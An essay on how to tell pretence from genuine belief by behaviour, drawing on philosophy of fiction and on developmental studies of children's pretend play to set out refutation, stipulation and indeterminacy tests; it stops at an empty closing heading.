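# Telling make-believe from genuine belief by behaviour: the tests of refutation, stipulation and indeterminacy

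## What separates pretending from believing

Make-believe, or pretence, is acting, speaking or thinking as if something were so without taking it to be so. Belief is taking something to be true. Children at play, actors and confidence tricksters all pretend, and some philosophers, known as fictionalists, think that much serious talk also involves make-believe. They hold that people use, or ought to use, a certain kind of talk without commitment to its literal truth, somewhat as they use stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) lists defenders of fictionalism about numbers, morality, religion and the mind. Judging whether fictionalists are right, or whether a particular speaker means what she says, requires a way to tell pretence from belief by what people do.

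Two tea parties show how pretending can look like believing. A host pours two cups of tea and hands one to a guest, who thanks her and drinks. A small girl tilts an empty toy pot over two empty cups and hands one to her uncle, who thanks her and pretends to drink. An onlooker too far away to make out any liquid sees much the same thing twice. If he keeps watching, he will notice differences. When the host's pot runs dry, she puts the kettle on, while the girl goes on pouring. The host keeps the hot cups away from the baby. When the girl gets thirsty, she leaves her "full" cup on the rug and asks for a drink.

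### What belief does

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich start from a commonsense picture of the mind in which beliefs and desires differ in what causes them and in how they interact with the rest of the mind. Perception produces some beliefs directly, and people infer others from beliefs they already hold. Beliefs then combine with desires to produce decisions. Philosophers call this kind of definition functional because it identifies a state by its causes and effects. Nichols and Stich use the term "Belief Box" as shorthand for a cluster of causal properties that beliefs share, not as the name of a place in the brain.

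On this definition, a belief guides action across many situations, supplies premises for inference and changes in response to evidence. In Nichols's example of such a change, he believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, then hears the bear hit the floor and the baby giggle, and several of his beliefs change at once. Nichols and Stich admit that they cannot explain how a mind finds the beliefs that need changing and leaves the rest alone.

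People do not always revise their beliefs promptly or fairly in response to evidence. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Nichols and Stich describe, heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to accept evidence of its ill effects. The heavy users presumably had beliefs about caffeine like anyone else, but their wishes affected how they weighed the evidence. Refusing to accept a piece of evidence is therefore weak grounds for concluding that someone is pretending.

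### How pretence produces behaviour

People draw inferences when they pretend as well as when they believe, so inference alone cannot distinguish the two. The psychologist Alan Leslie had children pretend to fill two toy cups from a bottle, then turned one cup over, shook it and put it back. When he asked which cup was empty, two-year-olds pointed to the one he had overturned, although both were empty.

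Nichols and Stich explain this by adding a second store of representations, the "Possible World Box", a workspace for describing how things would be on some assumption. A pretence begins when a premise such as "we are having a tea party" enters the workspace. The pretender's ordinary beliefs become available there too, except those that clash with the premise. The mind filters those out with the same machinery it uses to revise its actual beliefs. The pretender then draws ordinary inferences from what remains, so a child at the tea party concludes that an overturned cup is empty. When the premise and the remaining beliefs don't settle a detail, the pretender makes it up. For example, when Nichols and Stich asked students to act out a restaurant scene, one served an imaginary sword as a steak knife and finally pretended to behead a diner with it.

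To explain why a pretender gets up and pours, Nichols and Stich add ordinary beliefs and desires. The pretender has a belief about what would happen if the premise were true, and really wants to behave in a somewhat similar way. The premise itself never enters the Belief Box, so a child who talks into a banana does not end up believing that bananas are telephones.

People who are pretending act only somewhat as they would if they believed. One student, pretending to be alone at night with a noise in the basement, picked up a real telephone and dialled the emergency number, but made sure the call did not go through. She did not believe there was a burglar and did not want the police, and both facts affected what she did. A rival account, which Nichols and Stich reconstruct from work by Robert Gordon and John Barker, adds an imaginary belief to the pretender's real ones and has the pretender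 act on the resulting decision. That account needs something more to explain the student's precautions. The study provides good examples of pretence but does not test the theory. It was small and informal, with no statistics, and its ten students knew they were being filmed.

The account is weak where it relies on beliefs about what would happen. *Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, discusses his example of two improvisers who pretend to fight a duel, then pretend to mount pterodactyls and continue in the air. Neither of them believes that duellists would do that. The reply concedes the point and proposes keeping the workspace but loosening the rules for filling it, so that pretenders can embellish freely as well as draw inferences. Other philosophers doubt that pretending needs a separate store. The dispute is about the mechanism behind pretending,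 and an observer faces the same problem with the student and the telephone whichever side is right.

### Why conduct at one moment cannot settle the matter

The philosopher Errol Bedford argued that there is a limit to how far a pretender will go. A man who behaves angrily may be pretending, but if he goes so far as to smash the furniture, then on Bedford's view he is angry, whatever he says afterwards.

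J. L. Austin (1958), in *Pretending*, replied with the example of a man who bites the carpet. If convincing the audience matters more to him than the carpet, a savage bite may be exactly what a clever pretender would think of. Really angry people, meanwhile, often do nothing conspicuous. Austin concluded that however the man behaves, he could be angry or only pretending to be, depending on the circumstances. Pretending has limits, but passing them often does not make the pretence real. A party guest who has to play a hyena and takes a piece out of someone's calf, for example, has gone too far without becoming a hyena.

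In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe explains more usefully than Austin does which circumstances show that someone is only pretending to be angry. Her reply to him distinguishes four features of anger: its object, its expression, the feelings that go with it and its aims. Someone who watches a man shout and stamp sees mainly the expression, which can be flawless. But the observer might learn that the man did not mind what he was shouting about and knew that it suited him very well. Or the observer might learn that the man knew his victims enjoyed the "punishment" he handed out. Either discovery would expose the pretence, even if the acting had no flaws.

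Bayne (2003), in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending*, objects that this tells us how to diagnose pretence without telling us what makes it a fact that someone is pretending. The objection is fair, but diagnosis is the task for an observer who has only behaviour to work with. Anscombe's advice is to consider the whole story of an occasion rather than examine the performance more closely.

### Pretending, lying, supposing and acting a part

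Langland-Hassan offers an answer to Bayne's question in *What it is to pretend*. He begins with three people who seem to have little in common. A three-year-old crawls about saying "meow". A thief dresses as a security guard to get into a bank vault. Tom Hanks, filming *Cast Away*, yells at a volleyball. All three are pretending, but only the thief wants anyone to form a false belief.

Austin treated deception as central to pretending. In what he called the basic case, a pretender performs in front of other people to give them a false impression and so disguise what is really going on. His best example is a man who cleans windows in order to note the valuables behind them. The man really is cleaning the windows, and doing it well, but Austin counts him as pretending to clean them because the work covers up something else. According to Bayne, Anscombe instead explained the case by saying that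 the cleaner gives a false appearance of doing a job in the ordinary course of things.

Anscombe also denied that there was any basic case of pretending. People can pretend to be angry in a letter, with no audience in the room. A secret vegetarian in a society that punishes vegetarians can pretend to eat meat by having the butcher deliver to the door. Her general formula was "trying to appear what you are not", and she added that nobody can pretend by accident. The formula fits the thief and the letter-writer, but it fits a child playing alone less well, because the child is not trying to appear anything to anyone.

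Langland-Hassan therefore looks to the pretender's beliefs and intentions. In any episode of pretence, the pretender disbelieves at least one of the things pretended, but may believe others. Someone waving a hand can't be pretending merely to have a hand, because they believe they have one, but they can pretend that it is on fire. In Leslie's tea party, the children pretended that the overturned cup was empty and also believed it, so pretending that something is so doesn't require believing that it is not. The episode still meets the condition because the children also pretended that the cup had once held tea, which they did not believe.

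He requires disbelief, not just the absence of belief, because people can act as if something were true without either believing it or pretending. Suppose Bill does not know whether parking is free on Sundays, so he feeds the meter to be safe. He acts as if he had to pay, but he neither believes that he does nor pretends to. If he were sure that parking was free and fed the meter anyway, we would start to suspect that he was acting in a film or playing a game with a small child. In its final form, the definition is roughly that to pretend is to make something act or function, at that moment, like something that one believes it is not and will not thereby become. Many people who act on a claim they do not quite believe are in Bill's position, and it would be a mistake to classify what they do as make-believe.

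The definition also helps distinguish lying from pretending. A liar and a child at play both say things they disbelieve, but only the liar wants others to believe them. Evidence that a speaker disbelieves a claim therefore cannot by itself show whether he is lying or pretending. That also depends on what he wants his audience to think.

Supposing comes closer to belief than either. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, compared it to sparring. Sparring boxers go through the motions of a fight without trying to hurt each other, and someone who says "suppose the bridge is closed" goes through the motions of asserting something without committing himself to it. Ryle classed supposing as a kind of pretending. It usually doesn't meet Langland-Hassan's definition of pretending, since people often suppose things they think may well be true, and they need not act anything out.

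Ryle's main point about acting a part was that it is one activity with a two-layered description. Someone playing a corpse lies still, as a corpse does, but does so in order to resemble one, and has to be alive, awake and paying attention to do it. The acting adds no movements for an observer to find; the difference is in why the person moves or, in this case, keeps still.

Ryle also described a case that is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that pretenders disbelieve what they pretend. A child playing bears knows in the well-lit drawing-room that it is only a game, but he feels faintly anxious on the landing, and in a dark passage nobody can persuade him that he is safe. For Ryle, make-believe is compatible with every degree of scepticism and credulity. Langland-Hassan would presumably have to say that at some point along the passage the child stops merely pretending. Either way,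 a conclusion drawn in the drawing-room may not hold on the landing, so an observer should say when and where the evidence comes from.

Ryle held that make-believe is more sophisticated than belief, since people must learn to assert things before they can learn to assert them in play. Anscombe similarly asked why a six-month-old baby cannot pretend to be in pain. Bayne points out that her question goes back to Wittgenstein, who asked why a dog cannot. Wittgenstein answered that the surroundings that would make the behaviour a simulation are missing. If this is right, showing that a creature does not believe something is no evidence that it pretends, because it may be capable of neither.

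### Pretending that somebody else believes

People can also pretend about beliefs. Suppose the girl at the tea party announces, "Teddy thinks his tea is too hot." Her make-believe includes an attribution, a statement that someone or something believes something, but she does not take the bear to think anything. Now suppose her uncle later tells her mother, "She thought there was really tea in the cup." He may well be wrong, because the girl may only have been playing, but he means what he says, so he is not pretending himself.

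Whether the girl pretends that there is tea and whether the uncle pretends that she believes it are separate questions that need different evidence. The first depends on what she does with the cup when she is thirsty. The second depends on whether the uncle would act on his remark, for instance by warning her mother to expect tears, and whether he would take it back on hearing that the girl had asked for a real drink. The same distinction applies to philosophical theories. Some fictionalists listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that ordinary reports of what people believe are a kind of fiction. This claim is about the people who make the reports, so it needs support from what those people do.

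### One person's attitude and the rules of a game

Much make-believe is shared by a group, whereas an attitude belongs to one person. The most influential account of how a group shares make-believe is Kendall Walton's, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). As the essay *Non-Waltonian Make-Believe* explains it, a game of make-believe combines general rules about what to imagine with props, which are the real things the rules apply to. If the rule is that stumps in the field are bears, then three stumps by the gate are three bears in the game. If the rule is that rose bushes are tigers and nobody's garden has a rose bush, the game has no tigers.

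When a game treats stumps as bears, the actual stumps determine facts about the game that no player has decided. *Believing Where the Action Is* notes Walton's insistence that people can be right or wrong about what is true in a fiction. A player who counts two bears when there are three stumps has made a mistake, and the others can correct her by pointing. Orderly disagreement, with evidence on both sides, therefore does not prove that the people disagreeing believe any bears are there.

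Not all make-believe fits this description. *Non-Waltonian Make-Believe* objects that someone who walks down an office corridor and imagines on a whim that it belongs to a spaceship does not obviously follow any rule. A storyteller can also declare that there are unicorns without using any prop. The account is strongest for games that several people play together, where someone can get things wrong by the group's own standards.

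Shared rules can also remain in force when a participant isn't pretending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walton does not require speakers to actively pretend. They need only take part in a way of talking that rests on pretence, and they may do so from habit, without imagining anything. A participant may also believe what the others are pretending. If a younger brother wanders into the field, hears that there are three bears by the gate and runs home crying, his fright shows that he believes it, but it does not change the rules of the game, and the older children will probably carry on without him.

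## The three tests and what each can show

An observer who can't see how people act in private can still question them and note how they react. *A paradox of existence* (Yablo, 1998) suggests what to ask. Yablo wanted to know whether people who talk about numbers, sets and possible worlds mean it literally, and began with figures of speech that nobody takes literally. Someone who says that Anna has met the green-eyed monster means that Anna was jealous. An astronomer who says that the average star has 2.4 planets pretends to describe a single star in order to report on the real ones.

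Yablo then listed features that such make-believe objects tend to have, four of which can be tested. People are impatient with anyone who worries that the object may not exist. The objects are insubstantial, meaning there is little more to them than what follows from people's conception of them. They are indeterminate, meaning some questions about them have no answer. And they give rise to silly questions, which are about matters the make-believe does not cover. We know how big the average star is, for example, but it would be silly to ask where it is. The first feature suggests testing how people receive a refutation, the second what they can stipulate, and the last two how much indeterminacy they accept. Yablo warned that no feature is decisive and that not every make-believe object has all of them.

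### The refutation test

In the refutation test, an observer presents evidence or an argument against something participants say and watches whether they treat it as something they must answer.

The refutation test should work because evidence can change beliefs. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, argues that people have the concept of belief partly to pick out attitudes that evidence can change. Saying that Tom believes the bridge is closed tells others that they could offer him evidence about it. Flores concludes that anyone who believes something must have the capacity to rationally revise the belief in response to evidence. A pretender doesn't believe the claim, so evidence against it gives her nothing to revise. Yablo, for example, imagines someone answering a pedant with "I wasn't supposing there really was a green-eyed monster".

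People respond to a challenge in at least four ways. Suppose a woman says there is a ghost in the attic, and her brother tells her he went up and found a loose shutter banging. She may revise her view, say she is relieved and move back into the attic bedroom. She may defend the claim with reasons, such as footsteps she heard on a night without wind. She may dismiss the challenge, telling him not to spoil things, and carry on with the story. Or she may drop the claim at once, saying that of course there is no ghost and she was only teasing the children.

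If she revises or defends the claim, she is treating the shutter as relevant to whether there is a ghost, as a believer would. If she brushes the challenge aside or drops the claim, she may be pretending. Recording only whether she "stood by the claim" therefore doesn't show whether she believed it. The people who stood by it would include believers who defended it and pretenders who ignored the challenge, while those who gave it up would include believers who changed their minds and pretenders who never believed in the ghost.

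An observer has to see what else changes to tell whether someone has revised a belief or dropped a pretence. A woman who really believed there was a ghost in the attic used to avoid the room and now sleeps there, and weaker evidence might not have persuaded her. If she was only teasing, she slept there all along, needed no evidence to drop the claim, and may make it again later.

Jaquet and Naar's *Moral Beliefs for the Error Theorist?* sets out a criterion from the philosopher Richard Joyce that helps explain why pretenders drop claims so easily. For Joyce, one context is more critical than another if people in the first scrutinise and question the attitudes they hold in the second, but not the other way round. A believer assents to a claim in her most critical context, whereas a make-believer denies it there, though she assents to it in some other contexts. Heather Donahue, an actress in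 *The Blair Witch Project*, says in character that there is a witch in the woods, but would deny it when discussing the film. Someone who brushes aside a challenge may only be declining to enter a more critical context, so the observer should ask again when the game or performance is over.

Joyce's criterion relies heavily on what people say when they reflect. By this criterion, a philosophy student who denies in every seminar that tables exist does not believe in them, even if she puts her coffee on them and acts like a believer everywhere else. Jaquet and Naar themselves accept a critic's complaint that the debate about treating morality as a fiction relies on implausible assumptions about belief. What people say in a critical context is good evidence of what they believe, but an observer still has to compare it with what they do.

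#### Internal and external refutation

An internal refutation shows that a claim breaks the practice's own rules, while an external refutation shows that the practice's objects do not exist. In the game where stumps are bears, a player who says there are three bears by the gate has to answer the objection that there are only two stumps, but she can ignore the objection that stumps are not bears. A walker who really believes there are three bears by the gate has to answer both.

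Yablo and Gallois, in *Does Ontology Rest on a Mistake?*, debate a distinction of this kind that goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that meaningful talk about any sort of object needs a framework of rules for forming, testing and accepting statements. The rules can settle an internal question, such as whether there is a piece of paper on the desk. An external question, such as whether there are material objects at all, is an attempt to judge the framework from outside, which Carnap thought made sense only as a practical question about whether to adopt it. W. V. Quine objected that the distinction depended on a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which he rejected. Yablo, who wrote the first half of the paper, concedes this weakness and redraws the distinction as one between statements people make inside a game of make-believe and statements they make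 outside it.

Evidence from outside a story can be irrelevant even when the people in the story really existed. In *Telling Tales*, Eagle imagines a student in a tutorial on Thomas Pynchon's novel *Mason & Dixon*, which is about two historical surveyors. She says that Mason eventually came to admire Dixon for his bravery. Her classmates can disagree by citing the novel, but it doesn't matter whether the real Mason admired the real Dixon. So the kind of evidence people accept as relevant helps show what they are committed to.

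People also brush aside external challenges to things they firmly believe. Yablo notes that many people feel slightly ridiculous pondering whether Chicago exists. A commuter who laughs at a philosopher's proof that it doesn't may simply assume the proof contains a mistake. It helps to pose the challenge as a hypothetical. Yablo points out that we are confident nobody will discover that there are no people, but we know what would follow if somebody did, which is that no region is populated. The question "What if there is no green-eyed monster?" has no such consequence for what people say about jealousy. At best, they can hear it as the bizarre suggestion that nobody is ever jealous. Their answer shows that they are committed to jealousy but not to a monster.

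#### People who believe and ignore the evidence

Dogmatists are the hard case for the refutation test. Flores accounts for them by distinguishing between having the capacity to respond to evidence and exercising it. Distraction, a desire to keep the belief, social pressure or difficulty in suppressing automatic thoughts can mask the capacity, so that good evidence has no visible effect. An observer can try to remove the mask, for instance by raising the matter in private when little depends on the answer. If the person then begins to weigh the evidence, she probably believed the claim all along. If she doesn't, the observer has learned little, because something else may be masking the capacity, and this makes the theory hard to refute.

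Delusions further challenge the idea that beliefs respond to evidence. Patients are unmoved by evidence that directly conflicts with a delusion, and often respond to it with strange confabulations, made-up explanations that they offer sincerely. According to Flores (2021), philosophers who assumed that delusions don't respond to evidence concluded either that beliefs don't have to respond to it or that delusions aren't beliefs. Flores rejects their assumption. If delusions are beliefs that don't respond to evidence, the refutation test can fail even under ideal conditions. Still, a patient who invents an explanation for contrary evidence is treating it as something that needs explaining, whereas a child who hears that her toy teapot is empty doesn't feel the need to explain anything.

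The quality of the evidence matters too. *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025), a news article from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, describes work by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin, who found that people are more open to changing their beliefs than earlier research suggested, provided the evidence against those beliefs is strong. A person who dismisses a poor argument may just be judging it correctly, and some religious and political believers have ways of evading even good arguments.

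### The stipulation test

In the stipulation test, the observer picks a feature of the object that nobody has settled and watches how the others respond when a participant announces what it is. If they accept that her announcement settles it, the object may have only the features that the participants give it. If they ask how she knows, they are treating her announcement as a report that could be wrong.

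A novelist who writes that her hero has grey eyes cannot be wrong about it. As Eagle explains, the creator of a tale can make something part of it by saying it. Her audience understands this and does not hold her to the rule that people should assert only what they know. But if a biographer gets her subject's eye colour wrong, a reader with a colour portrait can correct her.

People who tell a story together cannot stipulate whatever they like, because they have to stay consistent with what the others have already said. Williams (2011), in *Incomplete fictions and Imagination*, also distinguishes two kinds of rule in Walton's account. Players can simply declare that there are space aliens, or they can adopt a conditional rule, such as that every stump counts as a bear. They choose the conditional rule, but the number of bears then depends on how many stumps there are. Similarly, no astronomer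 can decree how many planets the average star has, because the figure depends on how many planets and stars there really are.

Authors can also be ignorant of facts about their own characters. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, give the example of Katerina Ivanovna in *Crime and Punishment*, who has flushed cheeks and a persistent, bloody cough. She has tuberculosis, although Dostoevsky did not know that a bacterium caused the disease he was describing. Readers fill in the diagnosis from what they know about the real world. Williams states one version of the rule they might be using, which is that something is true in a story if it would be true if the story's basic events happened. An observer therefore has to find out where the rules came from as well as who made the latest announcement.

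#### Money and chess

The stipulation test goes wrong mainly because people sincerely believe many things that are true only because of rules. In chess, bishops move diagonally because the rules require it, and no investigation of bishops could show that they really move some other way. But a player who thinks that bishops move diagonally is not pretending. Her belief is true, and a beginner who thinks they move along the ranks is mistaken.

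Money is similar. A banknote is worth ten pounds because of how the law and other people treat it, and the central bank can end that by announcing that it will withdraw the note. A shopkeeper nevertheless believes that the note is worth ten pounds. If a customer tells her that the bank withdrew that design last year, she will check and may refuse the note. The stipulation test alone would suggest that she was pretending, but her response to the refutation shows that she was not.

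Yablo's remarks about the game of tag help to show the difference. Players make up the rules of tag and extend them as they go. They may decide, for example, that if the player who is "It" tags two people at once, both are It until one of them tags somebody else. But a tagged child really is It, because being tagged is all that being It involves, whereas being a bear involves much more than being called one.

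Langland-Hassan's definition makes the same distinction, since it requires a pretender to believe that the thing will not become what it imitates. Pieces of paper become money when a society treats them as money, but a stump does not become a bear however many children treat it as one.

An observer using the stipulation test should first ask whether stipulation can create the kind of thing in question. It can create things such as money and chess pieces, so people who stipulate facts about them may still believe in them. People who freely decide what something such as a bear or a ghost is like probably don't believe in it, since stipulation can't create one. They may be using a simplified model instead of pretending, though, as engineers do with frictionless slopes.

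### The indeterminacy test

In the indeterminacy test, the observer asks a question about an object that the practice doesn't settle. She then asks whether the question has an answer that nobody knows or no answer at all. She needs the follow-up because people find many questions tiresome, including some that have answers. Asking how many hairs the prime minister has will get much the same reaction as asking how many Sherlock Holmes has, even though only the prime minister has a definite number.

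Arthur Conan Doyle never states in *A Study in Scarlet* how many hairs Holmes has on his head when he first meets Watson, and presumably never thought about it. No research into the text or its author could reveal whether the number is odd or even. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Blumberg and Holguín quote, thought it absurd to suppose that such questions have answers.

Lewis's approach to fiction explains how an answer could be missing. A statement is true in a story if it is true in every possible world, or complete way things could be, that fits what the story establishes. Holmes is a detective in all of these worlds, so it is true in the story that he is a detective. He also has either an odd or an even number of hairs in each of them. But the number is odd in some worlds and even in others, so neither answer is true in the story. For a real man, only the actual world matters, so the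 question has an answer.

Silly questions often reveal gaps like this. Williams discusses Walton's example of someone who asks how Othello can improvise fine verse. If a real general did so, people would look for an explanation, however far-fetched, but perhaps nothing in the play explains it. Yablo's figures of speech lead to similar questions. If you have risen in my esteem, by how many inches? If I blew a fuse last week and again today, was it the same fuse? Williams adds that some silly questions may have answers, so laughter alone does not show that participants think an answer is missing.

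#### Unknown answers, missing answers and vagueness

Conan Doyle himself had a definite number of hairs on the day he finished the book, though nobody will ever know it. If his hair was thinning, there may have been no fact about whether he was bald, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. So questions about real people can also lack answers when the words are vague. Yablo and Gallois include the question of whether France is hexagonal, which has no simple answer. An observer therefore can't take every unanswerable question as a sign of make-believe, because people really believe that France exists.

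Making the words more precise can distinguish vagueness from a missing answer. If "bald" means having fewer than a thousand hairs, then Conan Doyle either was bald that day or was not. Whether Holmes has an odd number of hairs is already a precise question, but on Lewis's view it has no answer.

Open questions about what a real thing would have done are harder to deal with. Blumberg and Holguín ask how a fair coin that was never flipped would have landed if someone had flipped it. The coin was real, but no fact about it seems to settle the answer. The indeterminacy test is therefore safer with questions about what an object is like than with questions about what it would have done.

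According to Williams, learning that a question has no answer is supposed to end inquiry into it, but learning that one doesn't know the answer is not. It also seems out of place to hope or fear that something is so when one knows there is no fact of the matter. This suggests observers could look for signs of continued curiosity, but people who know they are dealing with fiction show these signs too.

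#### The view that every question has an answer

Blumberg and Holguín use this curiosity to argue that Holmes does have a definite number of hairs. Their main example is the final episode of the television series *JAG*. Mac and Harm are engaged but have jobs in different countries, so their friend Bud flips a coin to decide which one will resign and join the other. The series ends with the coin in mid-air. Blumberg and Holguín assume that the writers never had any intentions about how it landed.

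Viewers can't know or be sure that the coin landed heads. But they can reasonably wonder whether it did, hope that it did, and put the chance at one half. If the coin had a two-to-one bias towards heads, they could reasonably think that it landed heads. Lewis's approach has trouble explaining this. It implies that it is not true in the story that the coin landed heads, because the coin lands tails in some of the worlds that fit the story. A well-informed viewer knows this, so she should give heads a probability of zero and have nothing to wonder about.

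Blumberg and Holguín instead defend the view that only one world counts for each story. They argue that "it isn't true in the story that the coin landed heads" and "in the story, the coin didn't land heads" must be equivalent. Suppose that two worlds counted, and that the coin landed heads in one and tails in the other. The first statement would be true because the coin landed tails in one world, and the second would be false because it landed heads in the other. The equivalence holds in general only if a single world counts, and in a single world every precise question has an answer. Holmes therefore has an odd or even number of hairs, although nobody could know which, not even Conan Doyle.

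It is hard to see what could make one world, out of all those that fit the text, the world of the story. Blumberg and Holguín recognise this problem and try to address it through the comparison with the coin that nobody flipped. They also consider an objector who tells a curious viewer that there is no fact of the matter because the writers left the result open. They give this objection little weight because they regard "fact of the matter" as a semi-technical phrase rather than part of ordinary talk about fiction.

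That reply is the kind of evidence an observer using the indeterminacy test looks for. The test concerns what participants accept, even if they are wrong about how fiction works. If Blumberg and Holguín are right, people who say that Holmes has no particular number of hairs are mistaken, but they still show that they think of Holmes differently from how they think of Conan Doyle. The *JAG* example is a bigger problem for an observer who relies on what people wonder about or hope for, since viewers do both without believing that Bud or his coin exists.

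Williams also finds that different open questions in fiction call for different attitudes. Readers of *The Turn of the Screw* may imagine that the main character sees ghosts, or that she is suffering from delusions. Readers of a detective novel that never identifies the murderer should remain uncertain rather than decide that the butler did it. Williams suggests that *The Turn of the Screw* permits different games of make-believe, with ghosts in one and delusions in another, while every game that the detective novel permits leaves the murderer's identity open.

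The colour of Watson's eyes is a problem for this proposal, because the stories seem to leave it open in every game, yet readers may picture his eyes as blue. Williams replies that these readers are only supposing that Watson's eyes are blue, since they would not despair for him if they learned that all the blue-eyed people staying at his inn had been killed.

A fan's uncertainty can therefore look like a believer's, and the observer may need to ask what would end it. Blumberg and Holguín cite a magazine headline promising that a later series, *NCIS: Los Angeles*, would finally reveal who won the coin flip. Scriptwriters can settle how Bud's coin landed by writing a scene about it, but they can't settle how a real coin landed that way.

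### Using the results together

When the tests disagree, how a person responds to a strong external refutation once any game is over should usually count for most. This response bears directly on what the person takes to be true, while the other two tests bear on what they take the objects to be like. Evidence against belief is not enough to establish pretence, because the person may be unsure, like Bill at the parking meter.

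| Test | What belief predicts | What make-believe predicts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal refutation | Participants revise the claim or defend it with reasons | The same, because players also follow rules | The result cannot separate belief from make-believe |
| External refutation | Participants revise the claim, and related conduct changes, or they defend it with reasons | Participants brush the challenge aside or drop the claim at once, and nothing else changes | Dogmatists ignore good evidence, and sensible people ignore bad arguments |
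| Stipulation | Participants ask how the speaker knows, and think she could be wrong | The speaker's word, or a rule that participants chose, settles the matter | Rules really do create some things, such as money and chess pieces |
| Indeterminacy | Participants think that a precise question has an answer, even if nobody can find it | Participants accept that some precise questions have no answer unless someone makes one up | Vague words leave questions about real things open, and fans wonder about fiction |

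## Children's pretend play

Hardly anyone thinks that a three-year-old who pours from an empty toy teapot believes there is tea in it, so children's play is a good case for checking the three tests. If a test classifies ordinary play as belief, the test is probably wrong.

### Quarantining and mirroring

Philosophers and psychologists identify two features of pretend play. Quarantining means that events in the pretence don't affect what the child expects of the real world. A child who spills pretend tea doesn't expect to find the table wet. Mirroring means that events in the pretence follow from one another much as real events would, even when nobody has said what happens next. In the game, the same child treats the table as wet and may pretend to wipe it.

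Leslie's cup task shows both mirroring and quarantining. A child "fills" two toy cups, and an experimenter overturns one of them, then asks for the full cup and the empty one. Langland-Hassan's *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* reports that all ten two-year-olds got both right. Nobody had told them that the overturned cup was now empty, so they must have drawn on what they knew about real cups, which is mirroring. Their choice of the full cup is the better evidence of quarantining, because they treated it as full while believing that it was empty.

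Other experiments found that two-year-olds follow a pretence less reliably. In *The development of play*, Lillard describes one in which an experimenter poured pretend milk over a toy animal and asked children aged 28 months to choose the picture that showed how the animal looked now. The 16 children each saw three such episodes. Nine chose correctly twice and seven only once, and guessing would produce one correct answer on average. So a toddler who loses track of a pretence may simply find it hard to follow.

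By the age of four, children can mirror the real world in some detail in their pretend play. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, asked children to telephone their imaginary friends and invite them to the laboratory. One friend had to come from across town and took about eight minutes to arrive. Another brought an imaginary father, who took the only spare chair, so the friend had to sit on the child's lap.

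### Challenging the pretence

Children who are pretending should be able to step out of the game without changing their beliefs. Golomb and Kuersten (1996), in *On the Transition from Pretence Play to Reality*, interrupted the play of 45 children aged three to five at four set points. Some interruptions broke the unspoken rules of pretence more than others, and the kind of interruption influenced the children's responses more than any other factor. Even young children could switch freely between pretence and reality, as the refutation test predicts, but this does not show how they would act if something depended on whether the pretence was true.

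In another experiment that Lillard describes, a child and an experimenter imagined that there was a sock in a box, and then a second experimenter came in looking for a real sock. The children generally did not hand over the box, so they did not act on the pretence when someone really needed a sock.

Children of the same age respond differently when the challenge is to something they believe in rather than something they are pretending. Asked to justify their belief in the Tooth Fairy, some reply, "Who takes all your teeth if there's no Tooth Fairy?" They defend the claim with evidence, as the refutation test predicts believers will. Psychologists have even created such a belief by telling children at preschool about a "Candy Witch" who swaps sweets for a toy on Halloween night. Some parents then staged a visit, which did more to convince the older children than the younger ones. The Candy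 Witch is as unreal as the things children make up in pretend play, so the test detects a difference in the children's attitudes, not in the objects.

### Stipulated knives and invented friends

Rakoczy (2008), in *Taking Fiction Seriously*, studied what happens when somebody ignores a stipulation. An experimenter told a child that one clothes peg was a knife and the others were carrots, and the two of them pretended to peel, fry and eat the carrots. A puppet called Max then joined the game, said he would eat something too, and pretended to eat either a carrot or the knife. The experimenter looked away so that the child would not wait for her to correct Max. The 24 three-year-olds protested in 50 per cent of the trials in which Max ate the knife and 8 per cent of those in which he ate a carrot. For 24 two-year-olds the figures were 21 per cent and zero. Rakoczy notes that a shy child may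 notice a mistake and say nothing, so these figures may understate what the children understood.

One kind of protest was "No! This is not a carrot, this is a knife!" Out of context, this sounds like a sincere correction of fact, and an observer who had missed the start of the game might conclude that the child believed the clothes peg was a knife.

The children's protests also depended on whether the newcomer had joined their game. Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, had 24 three-year-olds pretend that a pen was a toothbrush. A puppet said either that he would play the toothbrush game or that he would rather draw, and then drew with the pen. Children protested in 44 per cent of trials when he had joined the game and 2 per cent when he had not. In another study, with 24 different three-year-olds, a yellow stick was a toothbrush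 in one game and a carrot in another. When a puppet used it as a toothbrush, children protested in 40 per cent of trials if the puppet had joined the carrot game and 13 per cent if the puppet had joined the toothbrush game.

The stipulation test predicts that players will treat the peg or the stick as whatever it is announced to be, and these children did. But people who enforce a rule are not necessarily pretending. Chess players would object if an opponent moved a bishop along a rank, but not if somebody used the bishop as a paperweight. The children's games, unlike chess, are pretence because no rule can turn a clothes peg into a knife.

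Players don't decide everything that is true in a game. *Does ontogenesis of social ontology start with pretend?* objects to Rakoczy and Tomasello's approach because natural necessity, as well as assigned rules, can govern what follows in a pretence. In Leslie's cups example, the players agree that both cups are full, and one is then overturned. A child who says it is still full has made a mistake about liquids. An observer should therefore apply the stipulation test to the premises of a game, since players may dispute the consequences just as they would dispute real ones.

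Experimenters have paid less attention to the indeterminacy test, but interviews by Taylor and colleagues provide some evidence. They asked 12 children, mostly aged four, about their imaginary friend's age, size, hair, eyes and clothes. None answered "don't know" to any question. Of 15 children without imaginary friends who described a real friend, six didn't know at least one answer. About seven months later, the descriptions of imaginary friends were as stable as those of real friends.

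Children with imaginary friends did not accept that some questions about them have no answer. They could make up any missing detail, while children with real friends ran out of answers. A consistent story does not show that the child believes it, either. It is more useful to ask whether the child could be wrong about the colour of her friend's eyes, and how anyone would find out.

### Kanzi and the empty cups

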